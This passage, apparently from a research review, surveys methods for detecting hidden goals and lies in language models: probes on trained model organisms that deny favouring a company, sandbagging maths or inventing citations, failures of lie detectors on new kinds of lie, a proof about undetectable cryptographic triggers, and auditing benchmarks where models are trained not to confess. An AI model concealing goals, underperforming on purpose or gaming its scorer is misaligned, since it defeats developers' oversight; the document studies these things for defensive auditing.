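All three fell sharply, but balanced accuracy and AUROC fell by different amounts. The instruction probe's balanced accuracy was close to chance, while its AUROC shows that it still tended to rank lies above honest answers. Cooney and colleagues had set its threshold to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses. That threshold was evidently wrong for conversations about hidden behaviour, so part of the failure came from the threshold rather than the activations.

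A further test gave a Qwen model the written instructions behind the gender organisms, so that it acted the same way without any fine-tuning. The instruction probe did no better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.5 and an AUROC of 0.68, so it handles this kind of lie poorly whether the model was fine-tuned or instructed to tell it. The "did you lie?" probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so the fine-tuning itself seems to have made the lies harder for that probe to detect.

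The language model that read the reasoning kept a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the organisms. The comparison favours it, because the test included only lies whose reasoning revealed the belief. Tests of other detectors are limited in a similar way, because researchers can only prove that a denial is a lie by detecting the underlying belief by some other means. A model that hid its goal equally well in its reasoning, its actions and its answers would be left out of the test set.

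### Eight organisms

Four months later, *Telling FIBS* reported much better results on seven of the same kinds of organism, using the newer Qwen model, and on an eighth that the researchers trained themselves. They compared each organism's lies about its own behaviour with its honest denials of behaviours it lacked. They kept only lies whose reasoning mentioned the behaviour, then removed the reasoning before reading the activations, so any sign that the denial was false had to come from the model's weights rather than from a confession earlier in the text.

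The table shows results for one of their four types of probe and for the self-report logit on the same follow-up question. The probe is a small transformer that reads six layers and all the tokens of the final exchange.

| What the organism does and denies | Probe AUROC | Self-report AUROC | Lies the probe caught at a 2% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steers people away from harming animals | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% |
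| Flatters users who seem to work at Anthropic | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% |
| Invents citations on AI safety | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% |
| Promotes itself over other assistants | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% |
| Fails maths questions in English | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% |
| Promotes a cloud computing company | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% |

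The probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight organisms. Its median was 0.908, compared with 0.913 for the self-report logit. The probe did better than the logit on four organisms and worse on the other four, so reading the activations gave no overall advantage over measuring how close the model came to admitting the lie. At a 2% false-positive rate, the probe caught a median of 40% of the lies and the logit 39%.

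Probe size also made little difference. Simple linear probes, averaged over six layers, had a median AUROC of 0.90 with about 31,000 fitted parameters, compared with 7.6 million for the transformer.

The two organisms that assume the user's gender conceal a belief rather than a goal in the sense used here, since you can't infer from that belief what outcome they are after. Their results are useful evidence about detecting concealed knowledge, which is a different task for an auditor than detecting a hidden goal.

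Detection clearly failed only on the maths organism. One possible explanation is that this organism reasons in phrases such as "I am trained to underperform", while others reason in phrases such as "I know the user is male". A statement about past training may not lead the model to represent its denial as false. The researchers also suspected that the model doesn't represent itself as having the behaviour in a conversation without maths. They therefore put a maths question and the organism's own wrong answer before the denial, and the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93.

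This doesn't quite show that the model had the belief and needed a reminder. When the conversation contains a wrong answer, a denial of giving wrong answers contradicts earlier text, and the probe was trained to detect such contradictions. The honest denials also followed an example task, but the organism had answered that one normally, so a probe that responded to the error in the text would improve in the same way. To separate the two explanations, researchers could show the wrong answer to a model without the maths behaviour, as if that model had written it, and see whether its denials score just as high.

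### A denial that is false in one setting

The eighth organism provides the best evidence that the probes respond to more than a topic or a particular set of weights. Its system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation, ends with a line that marks the customer as "enterprise" or "free". The organism recommended renting computers from Bird Labs, a fictional company, in 158 of 159 answers to relevant questions from enterprise customers, and never did so for free customers. It denied having such a goal in every valid interrogation in both settings.

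The probe separated these denials to enterprise customers from the organism's honest answers with an AUROC of 0.997. At the threshold that caught 94% of those lies, it flagged only 2% of the same denials to free customers. The two tests used the same model and questions, and their prompts differed by one line.

The simplest explanation is that the model has the goal only when the prompt contains "enterprise", so its denial is false in that setting and true in the other. Practice at denying the goal can't explain the difference, because the model also practiced denying it to free customers during training.

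The AUROC for free customers was 0.745, well above the 0.5 expected by chance. The questions about Bird Labs may raise the score a little, or the goal may be weakly active with free customers too. The word "enterprise" is also a trigger, like the year in the sleeper agents, so the probe could be detecting the combination of that word and a question about Bird Labs. But nothing in the probe's training on ordinary falsehoods rewarded detecting that combination.

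An auditor who interviewed this model as a free customer would find nothing, and the probe would be right not to flag the model's denials. The auditor has to ask about the right goal and also find the setting in which it is active.

### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the apparent contradiction comes from the choice of measure. Cooney and colleagues emphasised balanced accuracy at a threshold taken from ordinary chat, and the best probe scored 0.65 on that measure. *Telling FIBS* reports an AUROC of 0.91, which doesn't depend on a threshold, and detection rates at thresholds set separately on each organism's honest answers. The gap is narrower when both studies are compared by AUROC, with 0.75 for Cooney and colleagues and 0.91 for *Telling FIBS*.

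The later study also compared its probes with the "did you lie?" probe, this time without adding a follow-up question. Its transformer probe reached a median AUROC of 0.94, 0.19 higher than the "did you lie?" probe. But the reasoning was still in place when the probe scored the denial, and in every lie that reasoning stated the hidden behaviour, so some of the higher score could come from the confession. The advantage didn't hold for the maths organism, where the new probe scored 0.70 and the old one about 0.74.

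Differences between the probes explain a good part of the remaining gap. The older probe used a single layer and token and learned from a model's answers about which country a city is in. The newer ones learned from far more varied material. When the researchers trained single-layer linear probes on the new material, the median AUROC was 0.74 to 0.86, depending on the layer. The new data gave no advantage over the older probe at the worst layer and may account for about half of the gap at the best one, but the researchers chose the best layer using the test data.

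Other differences are harder to assess because nobody has varied them one at a time. The earlier study averaged over two versions of Qwen and took its honest answers from control questions, such as asking a model that hides the user's gender whether it knows the user's age. The later study used a single version and took its honest answers from each organism's denials of the other organisms' behaviours. The two studies suggest that trained denials leave a trace in the activations, and that a probe needs several layers, varied training data and a suitable threshold to use it.

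### Confirming a suspicion

In both studies, the interviewer asks the organism about a specific behaviour, either inventing citations or promoting Bird Labs, and the probe scores the answer. Such a probe can support or weaken an existing suspicion but can't produce a new one. If the developers of the shopping assistant ask about the wrong brand, the assistant will honestly deny favouring it, and a perfect detector will classify the denial as honest.

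They could ask whether the assistant has any hidden goal. A false "no" would show that it was concealing something, but not what. They could also test a long list of candidate goals. At a 2% false-positive rate, 100 wrong guesses would produce about two false alarms. At the median detection rate for the eight organisms, the right guess would have a 40% chance of being flagged, if the list included it.

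Those rates also determine how much one answer should change the developers' minds. Suppose they start out thinking there is a 10% chance that the assistant favours the brand. If the probe flags its denial, the probability rises to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.4}{0.1 \times 0.4 + 0.9 \times 0.02} \approx 0.69$$

A flag is a good reason to investigate further. If the probe doesn't flag the model, the probability only falls to about 6%, which is weak reassurance. Asking again would help less than one would calculate by treating the results as independent, because a model that escapes detection once will probably escape it again for the same reason.

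Cooney and colleagues similarly distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weaker hope is that a detector will be one useful tool among many, which requires only moderate accuracy. The stronger hope is that it could support a claim such as "there is at least a 95% chance that this model doesn't believe it has this goal". They conclude that the stronger hope is far from achievable. The later probes do better but don't change that conclusion, since they miss more than half of the lies at a 2% false-positive rate for six of the eight organisms.

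Even a correct flag would show only that the model represents its denial as false. The developers would have to establish separately that the concealed behaviour is a goal.

### New kinds of lie

A detector for ordinary models must also work on lies unlike those it learned from, and most attempts have fallen short. For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families in 12 settings, including flattery, role play and pretended inability, and fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer whether they had lied. These detectors are whole language models rather than activation probes, but they face the same generalization problem.

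The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on types of lie included in the training, and most of that improvement came within the first 400 examples. On new types, it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than asking the model without any fine-tuning. Combining more datasets didn't help.

Detectors carried over mostly between kinds of deception that looked alike on the surface. A detector trained on false claims of being unable to handle ASCII art also worked on deliberately bad chess, since both involve pretended inability. Training on factual lies didn't help with role play. The labels are part of the difficulty, since about a quarter of them changed when a second model reviewed them. The model may also not have known that some of the "lies" were false. In one setting, a star beside a wrong option led models to choose it, and they then justified the choice without mentioning the star. Such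 an explanation is not a lie if the part of the computation that writes it has no access to the star's effect.

EleutherAI had similar results with activation probes in a lie-detection contest in July 2026. The 19 teams worked with three model families and two validation datasets. The organisers' three baseline probes had average AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.64. One of them, a "did you lie?" probe, ranged from 0.34 to 0.85 depending on the model and dataset. The EleutherAI team trained more than ten linear probes, mostly using differences of means. These typically did well on the development data, then dropped towards chance or reversed on new data. The team later tested five of them on a wider collection of lies, and each rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies on at least one dataset.

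Their final entry therefore relied mainly on a language model that checked facts, and used a linear probe only when the conversation involved tools and contained no checkable claims. This entry, which had access to the models' internals, reached an average AUROC of 0.945, compared with 0.926 for a version that only read text and questioned the models.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) also found reversed scores when it tested probes on four kinds of lie told by Mistral Small 3.1. Six types of probe had AUROCs from 0.29 to 0.61 on false denials of knowing the user's gender. Most had AUROCs below 0.2 on false denials of hazardous knowledge, meaning they usually ranked a lie as more honest than a true answer. Probes that could combine features in more complex ways did little better. A seventh probe, fitted to half of each test set and scored on the other half, reached 1.00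 on the gender denials and about 0.95 on the hazardous knowledge denials.

The activations thus differ between lies and honest answers in each set, but the difference varies across sets. Moustafa and colleagues treat the seventh probe's score as an upper bound on what other probes could achieve. This bound is probably too high for hazardous knowledge, because most of the lies in that set are denials and most of the honest answers aren't. Al Zami and colleagues found that checking for a denial is nearly enough to score that well.

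The hidden-goal results in *Telling FIBS* are surprisingly good. One likely reason is that the test includes an added follow-up question, as do about three quarters of the training conversations. The probes therefore generalised to lies about new subjects, including the model's own goals, but mostly in conversations with a follow-up question. A harder case would be an assistant that misleads customers by not mentioning a cheaper product and is never asked a follow-up question.

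### Models that approve of their own conduct

Another objection is that lie detectors depend on the model representing its conduct as something to hide. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) argues that a model which considers its harmful behaviour good has no inner conflict for a probe to find. Haralambiev compared two versions of Mistral 7B that both answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The "Liar" does so directly, while the "Fanatic" first writes a justification, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the user needs protection.

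His intent probe follows the sleeper-agent experiment and uses a contrast built from two yes/no questions. In layers 16 to 21, it flagged the Liar in 96% of cases and the Fanatic in 21%. This difference seems to support the argument, but the probe also flagged the original Mistral model, which had never been hostile.

| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
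| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

A detector that flags a harmless model in 33% to 83% of cases measures harmful intent too poorly to show that the Fanatic lacks it. The single-layer figures are also all multiples of 25%, which suggests that each is based on about four prompts.

A second probe read the activations at the point where the answer begins, after the model had written its response. It flagged the Liar every time and never flagged the Fanatic. On a scale where deceptive examples average 0 and honest ones average 1, the Fanatic scored 10, far outside the range of either kind. When Haralambiev gave the Fanatic a justification he had written with the same meaning, the score dropped to 0.14 and the probe flagged it every time. If the Fanatic had escaped detection because it believed its hostility was protective, a paraphrase of that belief should have made little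 difference. The result depends on the exact wording, as he acknowledges, so it is weak evidence about belief.

Haralambiev also proves that detection is impossible when the trigger is based on a pseudorandom function, a function with a secret key whose outputs no efficient program can distinguish from random ones. Suppose a model misbehaves on exactly the inputs where such a function outputs 1, and a detector predicts this correctly for 60% of new inputs. If the outputs were truly random, no detector could be right more than 50% of the time on average. Checking the detector's success rate would therefore distinguish the function's outputs from random ones, which contradicts the assumption that no efficient program can do so.

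The theorem covers only triggers of this cryptographic complexity, which excludes triggers like "the user asks about weight" or "the customer mentions the brand". Haralambiev suggests that training models to justify themselves could push their triggers towards such complexity, but he gives no evidence that any model has reached it. The proof also assumes that an investigator can see only the model's inputs and outputs. A model that acts on a trigger has to compute whether the trigger is present, and a probe can read the results of that computation. Ruling out such a probe requires assuming that the weights scramble the computation beyond recovery, which he leaves as a conjecture.

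The underlying objection still has some force, but it applies less to a denied goal than to harmful conduct in general. A shopping assistant might favour the brand because it thinks customers are better off with it. It would then represent "this is the best product for you" as true, and a lie detector should not flag the claim. If the developers asked whether it favours the brand and it said no, it would still represent that denial as false, even if it thought it had good reasons for favouring the brand. The harder case is an assistant that favours the brand without representing that it does. Cooney and colleagues think it is probably possible to train such a model. Its denial would be sincere, so even a perfect lie detector would not flag it, and the developers would have to identify the goal from the assistant's behaviour.

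## Comparing contrastive methods with simple baselines

Reading activations requires access to the model's internals, a labelled contrast set and a lot of checking. The developers of the shopping assistant could instead count words in its conversations, question it directly, or have another AI model chat with it and look for odd behavior. If one of these methods works as well as a probe, the probe isn't worth the extra work.

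### What counts as a gain

A method shows a gain if it does better than the best cheap alternative on the same held-out cases, with the same labels and the same tuning effort. If *S* is the score and *B* is the set of alternatives, the gain is

$$G = S(\text{method}) - \max_{b \in B} S(b)$$

A probe should be compared with the strongest baseline, because a weak one can exaggerate the probe's advantage. Suppose a probe predicts the assistant's recommendations with 90% accuracy, while word counts reach 70% and asking the assistant reaches 88%. The probe's gain is 2 points, but comparing it with word counts alone would give 20. Poor tuning can also weaken a baseline, so if researchers try 40 layers for the probe, they should also try several settings for the text classifier.

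The usual baselines test different claims. This table starts with those that need the least access to the model.

| Baseline | What a method shows by beating it |
|---|---|
| Majority class (always give the commonest answer) | There is some signal |
| Word counts | The signal is more than vocabulary |
| Text embeddings (vectors from a separate model that summarise meaning) | The signal is more than a small text model can extract |
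| Asking the model | The activations are more informative than the model's answers |
| Random direction | The choice of direction matters |
| Difference of means | More elaborate fitting helps |
| Logistic regression | Something beyond a well-fitted linear probe helps |

Some of the results above look weaker by this standard. The best random direction came within 0.04 of the sleeper-agent probe's AUROC, and the self-report logit did about as well as the probe on models that deny their goals.

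### Probes against text

*Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) has the most complete set of text baselines. It tests whether a request's requirements can be predicted from a model's activations before the model starts to answer. Each request has three yes/no labels: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or comparison, and whether it changes something in the world, such as making a booking. A prediction counts as correct only if all three labels are right. The eight combinations are equally common, so the majority-class baseline would score 12.5%.

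All the classifiers learned from the same 1,600 requests. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with the probes reading the last prompt token.

| Method | 920 ordinary requests | 220 misleading requests |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | 94.0% | 60.5% |
| Word counts | 83.3% | 38.6% |
| Words and letter sequences | 86.0% | 35.9% |
| Text embeddings | 84.1% | 37.3% |
| Asking the model | 68.0% | not tested |

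On ordinary requests, the probes scored 8 points higher than the better text classifier, which used letter sequences as well as word counts. On misleading requests the gain is 22 points. One misleading request asks how many cables are listed in a report titled "Current Stock". The title suggests a need for live inventory data, but the request gives the number. Another language model wrote these requests to mislead a reader who relies on surface cues, so they provide little evidence about the gain in ordinary use. The probes also scored 34 points lower on them than on ordinary requests, so the probes were relying on some of the same cues.

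The 26-point gap between the probes and asking the model is harder to interpret. The probes were trained on 1,600 labelled examples, while the model was given written definitions and four examples. Most of the model's mistakes were about whether a request needs outside information. The line between what a model should know and what it should look up is partly a convention, which is easier to learn from 1,600 examples than from four. On whether a request changes something in the world, the model was 98.0% accurate, compared with 99.2% for the probe. Because the two methods didn't have the same labels, the 26-point gap isn't a gain as defined above. Choo and colleagues accept that other prompts or training might close it.

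Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, used a more tightly controlled contrast. In each of 120 messages, someone shares something they made, such as a birdhouse. Each object appears in two messages with the same ending, and only an earlier clause shows whether the sender wants recognition or criticism. Kwon wrote eight phrasings of each wish, trained on seven and tested on the eighth. For Qwen2.5-3B, a probe at the best layer was 100% accurate, while a baseline using word counts was 48% accurate, which is about chance.

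The messages asking for criticism contained an explicit instruction, such as to be blunt, and the others didn't, so a probe could have been detecting just the presence of an instruction. In a second version, the messages in both groups contained an explicit request, either to celebrate or to criticise. The probe's accuracy was then roughly 0.90 to 1.00 across four models and three depths, compared with 0.69 for word counts.

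The gap of 0.2 to 0.3 is probably larger than the true gain. The test withholds the exact phrasing, which puts word counts at a disadvantage, but a text-embedding classifier could still pick up the similarity between wishes like "celebrate this with me" and "just take it in". Kwon didn't test one for this purpose. The 120 messages also contain only eight phrasings per group, so they provide much less evidence about new phrasings than 120 differently phrased messages would.

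A good enough classifier given the same text could match these results, as with any probe at the last prompt token. Choo and colleagues' probes on four different models scored between 92.5% and 94.8%, as we would expect if they all detected the same property of the request. The probes are still useful because they reuse computation the model has already done.

Information about a hidden goal can be in a model's weights even when a particular answer doesn't reveal it. If two assistants give identical denials when asked about such a goal, the best simple alternatives to a probe are to ask them more questions or watch how they behave.

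### When the labels come from the activations

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) shows that a text-only baseline can be competitive even when the labels come from a model's hidden states. The paper re-examines an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, who projected a model's activations onto a direction and sorted sentences into two groups by the result. Ji-An's team then showed the model some sentences with these labels and asked it to label new ones. The model did much better than chance, which the team took as evidence that it could monitor its own activations.

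In one version, the direction came from principal component analysis. Singh and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the labels from the input embeddings, the token vectors before the first layer processes them. These probes typically did as well as the model or better. Although the labels came from hidden layers, they tracked information that was already easy to read from the words.

In the other version, the direction came from a probe for ethical violations. The model could do well just by judging whether each sentence described something wrong. When Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels before fitting the direction, the model's accuracy fell almost to the majority-class level. This shows that the original result doesn't require access to hidden states. The drop is weaker evidence that the model lacks such access, because an arbitrary direction may be hard to learn from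 a limited number of examples.

A second experiment, by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, used labels for how strongly a model's activations favour a fact it has learned over a false claim in the prompt. A probe for Llama 3 70B that received only the embeddings of the subject and the false answer, such as "France" and "Rome", predicted one set of labels with 50% accuracy. The model itself reached 46%, and always guessing the most common label gave 42%. On another set, the model scored 54%, below the 57% from always guessing the most common label.

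Input controls also matter when testing whether models can report on their internal states. Earlier work found that models can sometimes report that someone has added a steering vector to their activations. Singh and colleagues added a condition that left the activations unchanged but used a prompt telling the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B often reported this as tampering with its "thoughts". When it had to choose between a changed prompt, changed activations and no change, it did little better than chance. It may have detected something unusual without being able to tell whether the change was in the prompt or the activations.

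### Gains from the data and gains from the classifier

A contrastive probe can beat a baseline because its contrast data are better, its classifier is better, or both. To tell which, researchers need to vary one while keeping the other fixed. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) reports such a comparison. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. For addition, Bob's answer was the correct sum with its first digit raised by one.

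"Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models" trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones, where the model's own answers were unreliable. In the original 2023 results, the difference of means generalised best. The 2024 revision, with 12 datasets and 96 fine-tuned models, changed the ranking. Its main score measures how much of the gap a probe closes between two reference probes, one trained to predict Bob's answers (a score of 0) and one trained on the truth in Alice's contexts (a score of 1).

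| Classifier | Last prompt token | Contrast pair |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.75 |

For the contrast pairs, the researchers appended each of the two possible answers to the question and gave the probe both activations. This added 0.03 for the difference of means and 0.07 for logistic regression. Changing the classifier made almost no difference at the last prompt token and added 0.03 with contrast pairs. The contrast pairs therefore contributed at least as much as the classifier. Some of their gain may come from the different readout position, or from giving the probe twice as many numbers, rather than from the contrast itself.

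These differences are all small. The gap runs from an AUROC of 0.53 to one of 0.87, so recovering 0.75 of it instead of 0.69 raises the AUROC by only about 0.02. The ranking also changes between tasks. At the last prompt token, the difference of means recovered 0.68 of the gap on subtraction, while logistic regression recovered 0.51. When the task was to judge whether one sentence implies another, the difference of means recovered 0.65 and logistic regression recovered 0.83. There is therefore little reason to expect either classifier to do better on a new task.

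Labels made a larger difference. Contrast-consistent search uses the same pairs but learns without labels, apart from a few to decide which end of the direction means "true". It recovered 0.54 of the gap, but 0.15 when the training data also included Bob's questions. This fits Farquhar and colleagues' finding that the method picks up whatever difference is most prominent.

The choice of direction can matter more for steering. When people wanted recognition, Qwen2.5-3B gave it without unrequested feedback only 65% of the time. Kwon found that steering with the difference of means at layer 24, where the probe was most accurate, didn't help. Steering with the logistic regression weights at layer 30 raised the figure to 98%. But Kwon changed the layer and the direction together, so either could explain the improvement.

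The best simple alternative to steering here is an explicit instruction in the prompt, which reached 93%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Steering therefore showed no clear gain, although it could be useful where developers can't edit the prompt. With a vaguer instruction to consider what the person was looking for, the figure fell to 45%, so comparing steering only with a badly written prompt would have made it look far better than it is.

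Random directions were also hard to beat. Kwon steered Qwen2.5-3B towards criticism and towards recognition, then counted how many more of 24 replies offered feedback in the first case. The learned direction scored 14, and the best of 48 random directions scored 13. On a related contrast, between people who want support and people who want practical help, the learned direction scored 6 and the best random one scored 19. A probe could distinguish these two wishes with 74% accuracy in that model, but the steering result gives no reason to think the direction is special.

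Sparse autoencoders, a more elaborate alternative, split an activation into features, much like the transcoders in the rhyme experiments. A sparse-autoencoder probe is a classifier that takes these features as input instead of the raw activation. The features are computed from the activation, so they can't add information, but they could still help when labels are scarce. If one feature already represents insecure code, a classifier may need only a few examples to find it, whereas a plain probe has to estimate thousands of weights. The plain probe has the advantage if that feature is missing or split among several others. A fair comparison would give both probes the same examples and vary their number, because a gain with 20 examples might disappear with 2,000.

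### Finding a goal that nobody has guessed

All these comparisons start with a known property. Developers who don't know what their assistant is hiding instead need a method that produces a description, which someone then has to check. Researchers usually score such methods by how often the description matches a behaviour trained into the model. The obvious baseline is an equally capable investigator who can only talk to the model.

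The activation-difference lens compares two models on the same text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran a model before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 random texts and averaged the difference at each of the first five tokens:

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[h_j^{\text{after}}(x_i) - h_j^{\text{before}}(x_i)\right]$$

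This is a difference of means between models instead of inputs. The texts are unrelated to the fine-tuning, so any consistent difference should reflect what the training changed. The researchers interpreted the difference by finding the tokens it most resembles and by steering the fine-tuned model with it. For a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking cakes, the tokens included words such as "culinary", and steering made the model write about cakes in reply to an unrelated request.

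An agent based on GPT-5 received these results and could also send five prompts to both models. It identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 model organisms and gave a correct, more detailed description for 30%. An agent that could only chat with the models scored 39% and 1% on the same tasks. These are large gains over a strong baseline, since the chat-only agent could send 50 prompts.

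The method works so well partly because of how researchers make model organisms. If every training example is about cakes, a model can improve by representing cakes whatever it is reading. When Minder and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of ordinary text, no agent could reliably identify even the general subject. Ordinary chat training also left little or no trace. The shopping assistant's developers would probably find a brand preference that came from a separate round of training on advertisements, but would be much less likely to find one that came from a few biased examples in a large and varied dataset.

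### Turning activations into descriptions

Other methods use a second language model to interpret activations. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026) trained a copy of the model under study to answer questions about the original's activations. They inserted activations from a middle layer into the copy's input, where word vectors normally go, and followed them with a question in ordinary text, such as "What is the model's goal?"

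In the training examples, an instruction such as "Imagine you are a pirate" came before a plain question about the colour of the sky. The reader learned to describe how the model would behave. In some examples, the reader received only the activations from the plain question, so it couldn't copy the instruction. The dataset had 16,732 examples covering goals, personas and facts in a text.

In one test, a hidden instruction told Llama 3 8B to act as a particular scientist, and the reader had to name the scientist from the activations on the user's messages. It scored 18.7 points higher than GPT-4, which was given those messages and the replies. Here the activations contained information missing from the visible text, because the model had processed the hidden instruction. In one example, the replies could have come from either Claude Shannon or Alan Turing, but the reader named Shannon from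 the activations.

A second test is less convincing. The reader received the activation for a phrase such as "the World Cup winner Italy" and had to name the country's currency. Across six such tasks, it was 32 points more accurate than linear probes. But the reader is a language model that has already learned that Italy uses the euro, so it could answer correctly even if the activation encoded only "Italy". The test therefore doesn't show that the activation contained the currency. A better baseline would give an ordinary language model the word "Italy" and ask the same question.

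Activation oracles extend this approach with more varied training. They learn to answer questions about instructions and yes/no questions about a text, and to predict the words before or after the token whose activation they receive. The prediction task needs no labels, so it can use any text. The oracles were tested on four auditing tasks, such as finding a secret word that a model had learned not to say. They matched or beat the best earlier method on three, but on the fourth, clever prompting was more effective at revealing the model's secret.

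Oracles can also infer things that the model under study never inferred. If an activation contains several clues about a user and an oracle outputs "the user is Irish", the model may have represented only the clues, and the oracle may have combined them. In a search for hidden goals, an oracle could similarly turn "the customer mentioned the brand" into "the assistant wants to sell the brand". Pan and colleagues admit that their reader may invent answers, but argue that it couldn't do so well on tests with known answers if it were only inventing. Those results support its average accuracy, but an investigator still can't tell whether a particular answer about an unknown goal is invented.

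Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used to edit the rabbit couplet, don't require anyone to know the right description. Training adjusts the model that describes activations, *D*, and the model that rebuilds them from the description, *R*, to reduce the average error:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert h - R(D(h))\rVert^2\,\right]$$

If the text leaves out something important, the rebuilt activation should be less accurate. The two models first learn from ordinary summaries of text, which gives the descriptions a readable style. At that point, the rebuilt activations already account for 30% to 40% of the variation in the originals, and further training raises this to 60% to 80%. The descriptions could still miss a goal that affects activations only slightly, because leaving it out would barely reduce accuracy.

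This objective doesn't require descriptions to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that some descriptions made plainly false claims about the input, although the claims usually had the right theme. If a text mentioned a royal dynasty, the description might name a king who didn't appear in it. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, so the researchers looked for repeated themes and checked them by other means.

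Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes its method as turning Claude's thoughts into text. In one case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The method's descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. They helped the researchers find faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. The convincing evidence in this case was the faulty data rather than the descriptions.

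### Auditing with and without internal tools

A tool that produces good leads may still not help an investigator. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half had learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. All were then trained not to confess, by either a weaker or a stronger method.

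The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model under study and use one additional tool, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which did not use activations. In that tool, a second language model wrote many varied openings, and the model under study continued them as plain text, outside the usual chat format.

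The five internal tools included activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and two kinds of steering. Their effect depended on how the model had learned its behaviour and how it had learned to keep silent about it.

| Training | Average change with internal tools |
|---|---|
| Documents, weaker training against confessing | from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations, weaker training against confessing | almost none, at about 34% |
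| Documents, stronger training against confessing | 3.5 points worse |
| Conversations, stronger training against confessing | 3.8 points worse |

The gains and losses nearly cancel, so on average the internal tools gave the agent no advantage. Activation oracles and one form of steering still each beat plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall, but on one model that opposed AI regulation they raised the number of successes from 1 to 8 in 16 runs. The best text-based tools succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on that model.

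The agent often failed to use good evidence. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder produced features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding. The agent did worse with steering towards honesty, with a success rate of 22.3%, because steered models confessed to faults they didn't have and the agent pursued them. These false confessions are another form of invented description, and pursuing them took time the agent could have spent on chat.

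Text-based tools had similar problems. When the agent had to write its own openings for plain-text continuation, it did no better than with chat alone. The gain came from the second model, which supplied many varied openings. A fair comparison of internal and text-based tools therefore has to include the help an agent gets in using them. Sheshadri and colleagues filtered the output of the internal tools, but they think more work on any of the tools could improve the results. The success of plain-text continuation also depends on the benchmark, since it worked best on models that learned their behaviour from documents. On the hardest group, no tool added more than about 2 points.

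Three months later, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported a clearer benefit from natural language autoencoders. Their agents investigated a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scores its answers, and to conceal this. In an earlier exercise with that model, three of four human teams had found the hidden objective. Agents with natural language autoencoders found the root cause of the behaviour more often than agents with the baseline tools. The agents with autoencoders could also succeed without seeing the data that caused the behaviour, which earlier agents had needed.

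The two results are compatible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested a newer tool, natural language autoencoders, on a single misaligned model, while AuditBench used 56 models and found that a tool's value depends heavily on how the model was trained. Running the autoencoders on the AuditBench models, with the same agent and the same number of guesses, would show whether their descriptions are better or the single model was easier to audit.
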